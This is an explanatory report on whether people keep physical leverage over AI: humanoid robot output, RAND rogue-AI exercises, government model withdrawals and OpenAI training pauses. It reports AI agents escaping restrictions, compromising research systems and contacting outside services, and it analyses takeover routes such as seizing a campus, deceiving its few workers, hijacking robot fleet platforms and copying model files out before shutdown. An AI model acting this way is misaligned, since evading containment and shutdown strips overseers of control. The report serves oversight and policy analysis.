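Most parts would not hold production back. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use less than a thousandth of them. The tightest limit is precision reducers, the gear assemblies that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a type suited to heavily loaded joints such as the thighs. Factories make about 3 million of these a year, so the most humanoids they could supply is

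*3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 a year*.

Cycloidal reducers, a second type, set the same limit, because 2 million are made a year and each robot needs four. Strain wave reducers, a third type, would allow a million robots.

The real limit is lower because other industries buy reducers too. More complicated hands would lower it further. Tesla's latest Optimus humanoid has about 50 motor units in each hand, and if most makers copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers. The same supply would then be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year. Repair work may require such hands, so robots that could replace technicians might be harder to mass-produce than robots that carry boxes.

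Reducers are much easier to make than chips, though. They must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimeter, but they don't need a cleanroom. Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly, and Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. A demand shock could plausibly increase output tenfold to thirtyfold, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

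These limits explain why the final estimates are below the range based on wartime growth. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. Output above 15 million humanoids a year would require unusually good luck with reducers and probably also simple hands. Quadrupeds need fewer small reducers and could reach 8 to 15 million a year.

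### Humanoid output in 2026

Humanoid production in 2026 has grown almost as fast as the predicted doubling every six months, which would raise output from 16,000 in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The third quarter alone matched the 2025 total in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. If the fourth quarter only equals the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, a doubling time of roughly seven months.

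Other firms' counts differ widely, even for the same six months:

| Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|
| 19,100 worldwide | TechNode |
| More than 22,000 worldwide | Counterpoint Research |
| Nearly 25,000 worldwide | Gasgoo, citing IDC |
| More than 40,000 from China alone | Tao and Zhang |

The lowest figure comes from TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The next two come from a Counterpoint Research release (2026) and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports the highest, which comes from a Chinese industry committee.

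Part of the gap may come from differing definitions of a humanoid. The Chinese maker Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August, excluding its wheeled models (Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026)). Counts for 2025 also differ. Fortune (2026) cites just over 13,000, while Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 and found only about 10 percent in real-world use.

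How customers use the new robots supports Denain and Rivière's doubts about the trend. Entertainment, research and data collection took more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots between them. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places (Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026)). A boom in robot entertainers could end long before robots can maintain a power plant. But it pays for factories and reducer suppliers that makers of more useful robots could take over.

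Market researchers expect growth to slow. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 shipments by 2030, about a thirtieth of what a six-month doubling time would give. The research firm Omdia forecasts, according to Fortune, that annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s. Both forecasts are well below the 1.5 to 3 million that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, but they don't contradict that range, because it is conditional on a breakthrough in what robots can do.

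### What forecasters expect

Epoch AI released a set of questions on robotics with the forecasting site Metaculus. Thirty-one forecasters collectively estimate an 80 percent chance that some organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. Forecasters also expect Chinese companies to supply about 67 percent of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030, though only 11 people answered that question. These forecasts suggest that money may not be the main obstacle to expanding robot manufacturing.

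Forecasters expect skilled robots later than the scenario's 2027 breakthrough. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* gives an estimate of August 2030, from 19 forecasters. The estimate for robots building a small house by themselves is August 2032. If demand surged only once robots could assemble a computer, the three-year expansion would end in 2033 rather than 2030. It would also start from a larger base, since reducer suppliers would have had three more years to grow.

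In an older Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimate that companies will sell about 3.5 million humanoids for household work before 2031, which implies faster growth than IDC expects. If annual shipments for all purposes grew by the same percentage each year, from about 55,000 in 2026 to IDC's 510,000 in 2030, they would total only about 1.1 million.

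### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière's estimates could be far too low because they leave out two developments. They mostly set aside robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots. They also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, not AI systems smarter than people. Both developments would probably exist if AI were trying to do without human labor.

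*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes three stages that might follow if these developments came together. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and fully automated factories build more factories and robots, doubling their number about once a year. Finally, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

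People would keep some leverage in the first stage because they would still do the physical work, but they could lose it in the second. Suppose, as a made-up example, that making one robot takes 7,000 hours of robot labor, including its share of the mining, parts and factory construction. A robot working 20 hours a day for 350 days a year supplies 7,000 hours. Each robot could then make one more in a year, so the number of robots could double annually, and a million could become about a billion in ten years if none wore out.

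The second stage depends on AI doing all the mental work, robots doing all the physical work, and supplies of energy and materials growing just as fast. Commenters on *The Industrial Explosion* challenged the last two conditions. One objected that the essay ignores Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up ends up limiting the whole. In the example above, if people still had to do 5 percent of the work, or 350 hours per robot, making 10 million robots a year would take about 2 million full-time workers, and making a billion would take nearly 200 million.

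This is a strong objection to any forecast of explosive growth while robots can do nearly all, but not all, of the work. It no longer applies once they can do everything, so the disagreement is largely about how long the last few percent of the work will take to automate.

The same commenter argued that automated factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar if demand jumped. Ordinary metal seems unlikely to be the main problem. A billion 60-kilogram humanoids would weigh 60 million metric tons, about 3 percent of the steel the world makes in a year. Specialized parts are a more serious limit. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Robots might build the missing reducer factories, but they would need machine tools, magnets and electricity, each with its own supply chain.

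Some people expect superintelligent AI to overcome such limits very quickly. One commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a forum version of Todd's essay, guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter argued that bottlenecks depend partly on who manages them, since SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin.

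That comparison is reasonable evidence that better management can speed up industry several times over, but the guess requires a much larger speedup. Production would have to double 14 times in a year from its 2026 level, or once every 26 days. Wartime synthetic rubber, the fastest case that Denain and Rivière found, doubled a little more than twice a year. Even if superintelligence arrived when factories were making 10 million humanoids a year, output would have to double about every eight weeks.

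### What robot numbers leave out

People could still have leverage over AI even if there were many robots. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people. Replacing 20 million workers would take 40 million robots if each robot did half as much in a day as a person. If each robot lasted five years, factories making 3 million a year could maintain at most 15 million robots, while factories making 10 million a year could maintain 50 million.

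A partial seizure might need very few robots. By the earlier estimate, 18 could replace the failed processors on a large campus if they had the skill. Twenty capable repair robots at one isolated site could therefore weaken people's leverage more than 50,000 humanoids in theme parks and laboratories would.

An AI system protected by the Chinese state could draw on far more robots than one confined to a campus in Texas. About 78 percent of the humanoids IDC counted in the first half of 2026 were in China (Gasgoo). China also installed more industrial robots in 2024 than all other countries combined, according to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*. Military robots could add to the danger by guarding a site against police or soldiers. Metaculus forecasters give a 50 percent chance that some armed force will deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before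 2031.

Remote control of robots can increase or reduce human leverage over AI. Chinese makers increasingly lease their robots, and Counterpoint Research expects companies to set up central platforms for managing and maintaining them. The company running such a platform might be able to stop thousands of robots with one command. An AI system that took over the platform could take control of those robots without building or buying any.

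Suppliers could also withhold parts, but this would work only if the countries that make them joined in. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* estimates that China makes 90 percent of the permanent magnets used in the motors and 40 percent of the precision bearings. An embargo on magnets would therefore achieve little without China, which could block most of the supply by itself.

Like a chip embargo, a parts embargo would leave existing robots working until they broke. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September, describes long-term maintenance as a separate challenge from prototyping and mass production. Whoever seized a fleet could keep it running longer by stripping some robots to repair others, but identical machines tend to wear out in the same places. If the forearm usually failed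 first, as Figure found at BMW, the broken robots might supply plenty of legs but very few working forearms.

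## Exercises and real cases of halting AI

Physical leverage over AI is useful only if people decide to use it in time, and there is little evidence on whether they would. The evidence consists mainly of a study of last-resort measures, a set of tabletop exercises, and a few occasions in 2026 when a company stopped work on its own models or withdrew them on government orders. The companies cooperated each time, so nobody knows how a halt would go if the owner or the AI system resisted.

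### Last resorts against a system that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND considers a worst case in which an AI system has spread around the world and threatens human well-being or the survival of governments. He examines three responses that a single country could in principle carry out quickly: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI to fight the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports his conclusion that none of them is reliable, and that all three involve great uncertainty, catastrophic collateral damage and major obstacles to carrying them out.

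An electromagnetic pulse of this kind comes from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth and can disable electronics and power grids over a huge area. Its effects are hard to predict. When the United States tested a nuclear weapon above the Pacific in 1962, the pulse put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,450 kilometers away, but most electrical equipment there kept working. A pulse strong enough to stop computers worldwide would also stop hospitals and water pumps, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Much of the damage comes through long power lines, so a campus with its own generators might suffer less than the towns around it.

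Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might not be possible. According to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, Vermeer considers several ways to do it and finds that the network has too many cables and too much built-in redundancy. A shutdown would stop copies of the system from spreading over the internet, but every existing copy would keep running in its data center, and people would lose the communications they needed to find them.

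Specialized AI would have to be capable enough to beat the rogue system, which could make it dangerous too. The rogue system might also use the specialized AI to its own advantage.

Vermeer studied only measures with global reach, not local ones such as shutting down a single data center. Local measures do far less harm, and they are the ones that physical chokepoints make possible. His findings therefore strongly support stopping a dangerous system while it is still in a few known places.

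### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also studied how officials might respond to a rogue AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

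The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

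In the first half, the players' main difficulty was working out who had attacked. The response they favored depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Favored response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and block further moves, for example near Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly with other countries to stop it spreading | Vital partner |

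The players thought the United States could not do all of these at once. It would be very hard to send forces toward the Taiwan Strait while asking China for close cooperation against a rogue AI system. A wrong guess could therefore be worse than a delay, because it could drive away China, whose help mattered most.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. The first is encouraging for physical leverage, since officials who know which site is involved can cut it off before they identify the attacker.

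In all four runs, the players wanted to turn off infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They had trouble deciding what to shut down because they did not know which systems were most at risk, or what harm a shutdown would do to the economy and to people who relied on those systems. They would also have needed quick help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and operated the machines. Some players suggested building physical off switches into such products, since a compromised machine might ignore a software command. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

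Once the players knew AI was responsible, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks officials would use to coordinate. Two groups disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, since people might also wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

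Exercises like this show which questions officials will ask and which plans they lack. They can't show whether a shutdown would work, because no real machine has to stop and no opponent adapts to the players' choices. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view, and they made small changes to the scenario between runs. The players probably had an easier task than officials would have in a real crisis. They knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they had reason to suspect it from the start, and after about an hour someone told them the cause. Real officials might argue about the cause for months. But the scenario also gave the agents a worldwide head start, so the players' pessimism is weak evidence about a partial seizure of one campus.

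RAND planned further runs in which players could identify an attacker quickly. If those players still hesitated, something other than attribution would be holding them back, such as the damage a shutdown would cause.

### The government order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government made the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on July 1. The government used export controls, the laws that restrict which technology foreigners may receive. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the order as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A ban on foreign users can lead a company to withdraw a product from everyone, because it can't easily check each customer's nationality. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation,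 2026) gives the government's reason as security fears.

This case shows that a government can take a leading AI model off the market quickly, without sending anyone to a data center. But the order worked because Anthropic obeys US law and has a lot to lose by breaking it. The order also stopped only the service, and Anthropic kept the model files and chips that could do other work. The same order would have had little effect on a stolen copy running in another country.

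Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that there had been "no preparatory work" for such a decision and no hiring of the necessary experts, PYMNTS reports. Khan thought the government had overreacted, but his complaint matches what the RAND players said about their own lack of plans.

The government has since had more practice. Later in June it pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. In August it reportedly finalized an officially voluntary framework for advanced models, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues is voluntary in name only. Regular dealings like these could give officials the contacts and technical knowledge they would need in an emergency. But the dealings mostly concern which models a company may release, and a company could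 be running a dangerous system internally long before any release.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's halts in 2026 are closer to the kind of emergency that physical leverage is meant for, because they followed cases in which its agents escaped their restrictions. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down a software service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, then restored the service with restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the newest models it planned to release.

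On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. It moved work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used by models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent. But OpenAI gave other models more, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, so total computing use barely changed. Pausing a model is therefore very different from switching off hardware. If the dangerous system had been one of the other models, the pause might have given it more computing power.

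In the next incident, on September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

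A more ambitious system could do a lot in that time. With a connection of one gigabit per second, it could send out a terabyte of files, about the size of a large model, in

*8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds*,

or about 2.2 hours. The September model used its access to consult a chatbot, but the same delay could have been enough for another system to copy itself elsewhere.

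IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25 and ended it on October 1. The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the services that OpenAI sells to developers, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Because the pause disrupted OpenAI's research but not its customers, it is weak evidence that the company would shut down products that hundreds of millions of people use.

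OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models stop too, so disabling it should not let them keep running. Training is now done offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

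The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. In September, if the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a stop at once, a system this fast would have ended the run less than 19 minutes after the escape, instead of nearly three hours, and almost all of those minutes would have been spent noticing the problem. Deciding can take longer when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a useful rule for the most serious alerts: staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In RAND's exercise, doubt led to more discussion instead.

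No outside authority made OpenAI pause. In its safety policy, the company promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but Fortune (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. During OpenAI's August slowdown, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

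In both the June withdrawal and the September pause, the company controlled its own machines and wanted to comply. Nobody had to cut off power, block a delivery or enter a building against the owner's will. The September model broke a rule about internet access but did nothing to prevent people from stopping it by hand.

### Why people might wait too long

People may not notice a problem until long after it begins. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Anthropic found three escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. 北京商报 reports that two of the affected companies noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them. A system trying to stay hidden could go unnoticed for longer, especially if it paid its bills.

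Once people suspect a system, they have to weigh the cost of stopping it against the chance that they are wrong. In a simple model, stopping it is worthwhile when

*p > C ÷ L*,

where *p* is the probability that the system is out of control, *C* is the cost of stopping it, and *L* is the damage it would do if it really were out of control and people left it running. If a shutdown costs $10 billion and the damage would be $1 trillion, a 1 percent chance is enough to justify acting. If banks, hospitals and delivery firms have come to depend on the system and the shutdown would cost $200 billion, the probability has to reach 20 percent. Convincing evidence might arrive only after the system has spread.

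Real officials would probably demand even more certainty than this. The public would see the damage from a shutdown immediately but might never know what the shutdown had prevented. An official who shut down a harmless system could lose their job. The players in RAND's exercise wanted better estimates of the damage to be ready before a crisis, which would at least keep fear of unknown damage from adding to the delay.

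Copies in several countries make the problem harder. AI companies already run their models in many data centers, and a government can usually give orders only on its own territory. Suppose a system has copies in ten countries, and each has a 90 percent chance of shutting them down in time. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is only

*0.9¹⁰ = 0.35*.

A single country that protects its copy can undo the work of the other nine. The players in all four runs therefore wanted a back channel to China set up in advance, so the two governments would not have to start by convincing each other that the threat was real.

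Owners may also resist, for example by calling an alarm false and asking a court for more time. Officials might struggle to prove otherwise because, as Smith and colleagues note, the US government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about what the AI system was doing. An uncooperative owner could refuse to shut the system down and withhold the evidence that would justify forcing a shutdown. If the AI system was managing the owner's records, even an honest owner might pass on false information.

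Delay also makes a later cutoff less effective. With six more months, a campus can stockpile parts, finish its own power plant or send copies of its AI abroad. Each of these raises its endurance, the time it could keep running after people cut it off. Waiting leaves officials able to act later only while the physical chokepoints still work, though they may see it as the cautious choice.

### The case that large sites are easy to stop

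Some strategists think states have more power over AI than these problems suggest. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a doctrine called mutual assured AI malfunction. They argued that if one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using anything from covert cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. Every major power knows this, they argued, and so has a reason to hold back. They think the doctrine already describes the situation, because advanced AI projects are relatively easy to disable.

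If that premise is right, it also applies to a large seized campus, which can't move and is hard to hide. A rival government would have to get past another state's defenses to stop such a site, while the host government has police, maps, legal powers and probably former employees willing to help. If foreign saboteurs could disable a well-defended project, the host government should be able to close an ordinary commercial one.

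This is a good argument about ability, but most of the reasons for delay would remain. States would still have to notice the danger and agree on its cause. If the host government protected the system, others could stop it only by attacking that country, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centers could start a war. Leaders might reasonably prefer an uncertain risk from AI to an obvious risk of nuclear war, and their rivals would know this.

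The threat of sabotage also works better on governments than on AI systems. A government may slow a project down to protect its data centers, while a rogue system that expected an attack might spread copies of itself beforehand. Iraq did something similar after Israel bombed its Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, moving its weapons program into secret and more scattered facilities. Training a leading model takes too much hardware to scatter easily, so sabotage would remain effective against projects to build stronger AI. It would be much less effective against a finished model, which can run on a few racks.

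Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to track where advanced chips are and protect model files from theft. Both measures would make physical leverage easier to use, because officials would have a better list of sites to search and fewer stolen copies to look for.

Other proposals could make AI harder to stop. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urges the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to prepare defenses against enemies that use AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster without racing to build advanced AI or restricting progress toward it. Resilience makes sense against a hostile state, but some forms of it would also protect a rogue system. For example, if companies kept spare computing in several regions, American AI services could survive an attack on one campus, but officials would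 have to shut down more campuses to stop a rogue system.

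## Forecasts, and the indicators that human leverage is ending

Officials who hesitate to cut off an AI system need to know how much longer they will be able to do so. The clearest dated forecasts are for a later and more extreme point, when AI is self-sufficient and could keep going with no people at all. In a conversation published in Asterisk magazine in June 2026, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

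People could lose their leverage over one campus well before either date, because the campus would only have to outlast a cutoff. To judge how close a site is to that point, officials would need measurements such as how many days of fuel it holds and how long it can run without a repair crew. Companies and governments publish very few of these measurements.

### What the forecasts imply

Lee is less dismissive of self-sufficient AI than he first appears. He gives it a less than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2046 and a 50 percent chance by 2076, which implies a more than 40 percent chance that it arrives in the three decades between.

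In January 2026, Cotra forecast that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries. She thought they might reach this point within five years.

In a separate post in Planned Obsolescence, she also gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5 percent chance by the end of 2026, and unrecoverable loss of control a 0.5 percent chance. The main route to self-sufficiency would begin with AI systems better than the best human experts in every field. They would quickly find ways to run industry with the 10,000 or so humanoids that factories were then making each year, or with other machines already in place. By unrecoverable loss of control, she meant AI systems that answer to nobody and could withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy them. The second probability is lower, presumably because a self-sufficient AI population might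 still obey people.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoids aren't very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects the problem is mostly bad brains, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make tens of thousands of existing robots useful. Lee wouldn't be surprised if good enough brains arrived within ten years, but he doubts there would be enough good bodies for them to operate.

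Lee says robots dance well, because dancing is mostly physics, but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. He adds that they wear out quickly, and that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for 10 to 30 years.

Robot trials in 2026 gave each of them some support. Better software let one model fold shirts with arms it had never used for laundry, while a humanoid with five-fingered hands failed in nearly two thirds of its attempts to screw in a light bulb.

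Cotra asked Lee what he would think if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs would then fall predictably, but he didn't think the trend would settle the matter, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however many the factory makes.

Their views on the build-out itself are closer than their forecasts. Factories will probably make about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. If output doubled every year, then by 2037 they would make

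*54,000 × 2¹¹ ≈ 110 million a year*.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Even with the annual doubling Cotra assumes, the build-out would take about 10 years, the low end of Lee's range. Cotra and Lee mainly disagree about when the build-out starts. Cotra thinks the robots now shipping may already count as the start, while Lee thinks nobody has built the right prototype yet.

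### Lunch robots and driverless taxis

Lee is cautious because he has seen robots that worked well spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he guesses that they needed more engineering to become reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch doesn't pay much.

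Lunch delivery's thin profits make it a weak comparison for AI. The moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that automating a chip plant would pay far better. The same is true of data centers. If a 1-gigawatt campus earns at least $10 billion a year, its owner can afford engineering that a lunch-delivery company cannot.

Waymo is a better example for Lee's argument. Ten years ago, he says, its software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and people tried to work out when it would reach 99.99 percent, which meant cutting failures a hundredfold. Nobody predicted well how long that would take. Repair robots could face the same long wait between a good demonstration and dependable work.

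But a driverless taxi puts passengers and strangers at risk, so it needs regulators' approval and must be extremely safe before it can carry anyone. A robot that replaces processors in a locked hall mostly risks damaging equipment, and its owner can decide how many broken parts to accept. Lee's experience is therefore a better guide to mines, power lines and roads than to the inside of a data center.

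### The last 1 percent of each job

Even if robots improve quickly, Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of most jobs and keep a person for the rest. An arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can put a box of parts beside it and repair it when it breaks. Companies would then build many more of these setups.

This has a consequence that is easy to miss. As a rough rule,

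*people needed = people needed today × share of work left to people × growth in output*.

Suppose the existing AI population needs 20 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. If people keep only 1 percent of the work and output stays the same, the number falls to 200,000. If the industry also grows a hundredfold, the number returns to 20 million. People could therefore keep their leverage over the AI industry as a whole despite a great deal of automation, provided the industry kept growing and the last 1 percent of the work could not be automated.

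A single seized campus is different because it doesn't need to grow. If it employs 500 people and machines take over 99 percent of their work, the remaining work would require five people, whom an AI system could bribe or deceive.

Lee thinks tens of millions of people would still have to work even if AI made every decision and directed them through earpieces. He later said he wasn't sure whether the number was millions or hundreds of millions, but he doubts a few thousand could ever be enough. He expects AI to be able to direct workers this way at least a decade before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

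Lee therefore sees humanoids as the sign to watch. If robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids, people are probably still doing the part that machines can't. If humanoids take over more and more jobs without anyone redesigning the work, he could imagine them reaching 100 percent after a decade or so. Cotra would count automation of any kind, though she concedes that the last step may need humanoids or something more exotic.

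### Forecasts by other methods

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), an April post in Planned Obsolescence, gives dates for some of the stages on the way to self-sufficiency. Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and said she wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. She thought parity might take a couple of years more, and she expected supremacy in research within another year after that, which adds up to about 2031. The physical stages would then depend mainly on putting AI into enough workplaces and building enough machines for it to operate.

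Events since then have made the research dates look late. METR, which evaluates AI systems and employs Cotra, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra, who had no part in the investigation, wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

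In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) instead used a simulation from their group, the AI Futures Project, that generates many possible paths for AI progress. They kept only the paths that matched their inference from METR's report that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times the historical pace. Among those paths, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. The term means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

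Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had assigned a probability of under 4 percent to a speed-up this large by November. The group acknowledges that keeping only a model's rarest paths is risky, since the surprise may mean that the model itself is wrong, but it reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

Other forecasters are less certain of a fast takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an explosion in AI research produces systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He also expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry and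 do similar simple jobs at about human speed, a prediction that anyone can check soon.

In the scenario *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, household robots in 2028 to 2030 are at about the stage Waymo had reached in 2025, when its cars worked but were far from universal. That fits reasonably well with the Metaculus estimate that robots will be able to assemble a computer by August 2030.

Nearly all the news behind these shorter forecasts concerns software. If Cotra is right that robots mostly lack good enough software, faster AI research should bring self-sufficiency forward by almost as much. But if Lee is right about the hardware, self-sufficiency would still have to wait for durable machines, even if the software arrives sooner. Much smarter AI systems might also design better hands and motors, though Lee thinks this could take decades.

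### Why no track record exists

Forecasters do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions and contracts with known outcomes. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, over periods from hours to years, but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how quickly this skill declines on less conventional ones.

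Self-sufficiency is a very unconventional subject for a forecast. It can happen for the first time only once, so nobody can score a hundred such forecasts for accuracy. Lee's median date is half a century away. The definition also depends on what would happen if every human died, which nobody could observe and report. Even in 2036, Cotra and Lee might look at the same factories and disagree about whose forecast was right.

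Superforecasters and AI company leaders have erred in opposite directions on related questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

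Cotra has made the same kind of mistake. In January 2026 she guessed that by December the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. By March a newer model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

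Lee made the opposite mistake with the lunch robots, expecting them to spread faster than they did. People have recently been too pessimistic about software and, at least in his examples, too optimistic about machines. Self-sufficiency requires both, so neither record shows whether a forecast of it should be moved earlier or later.

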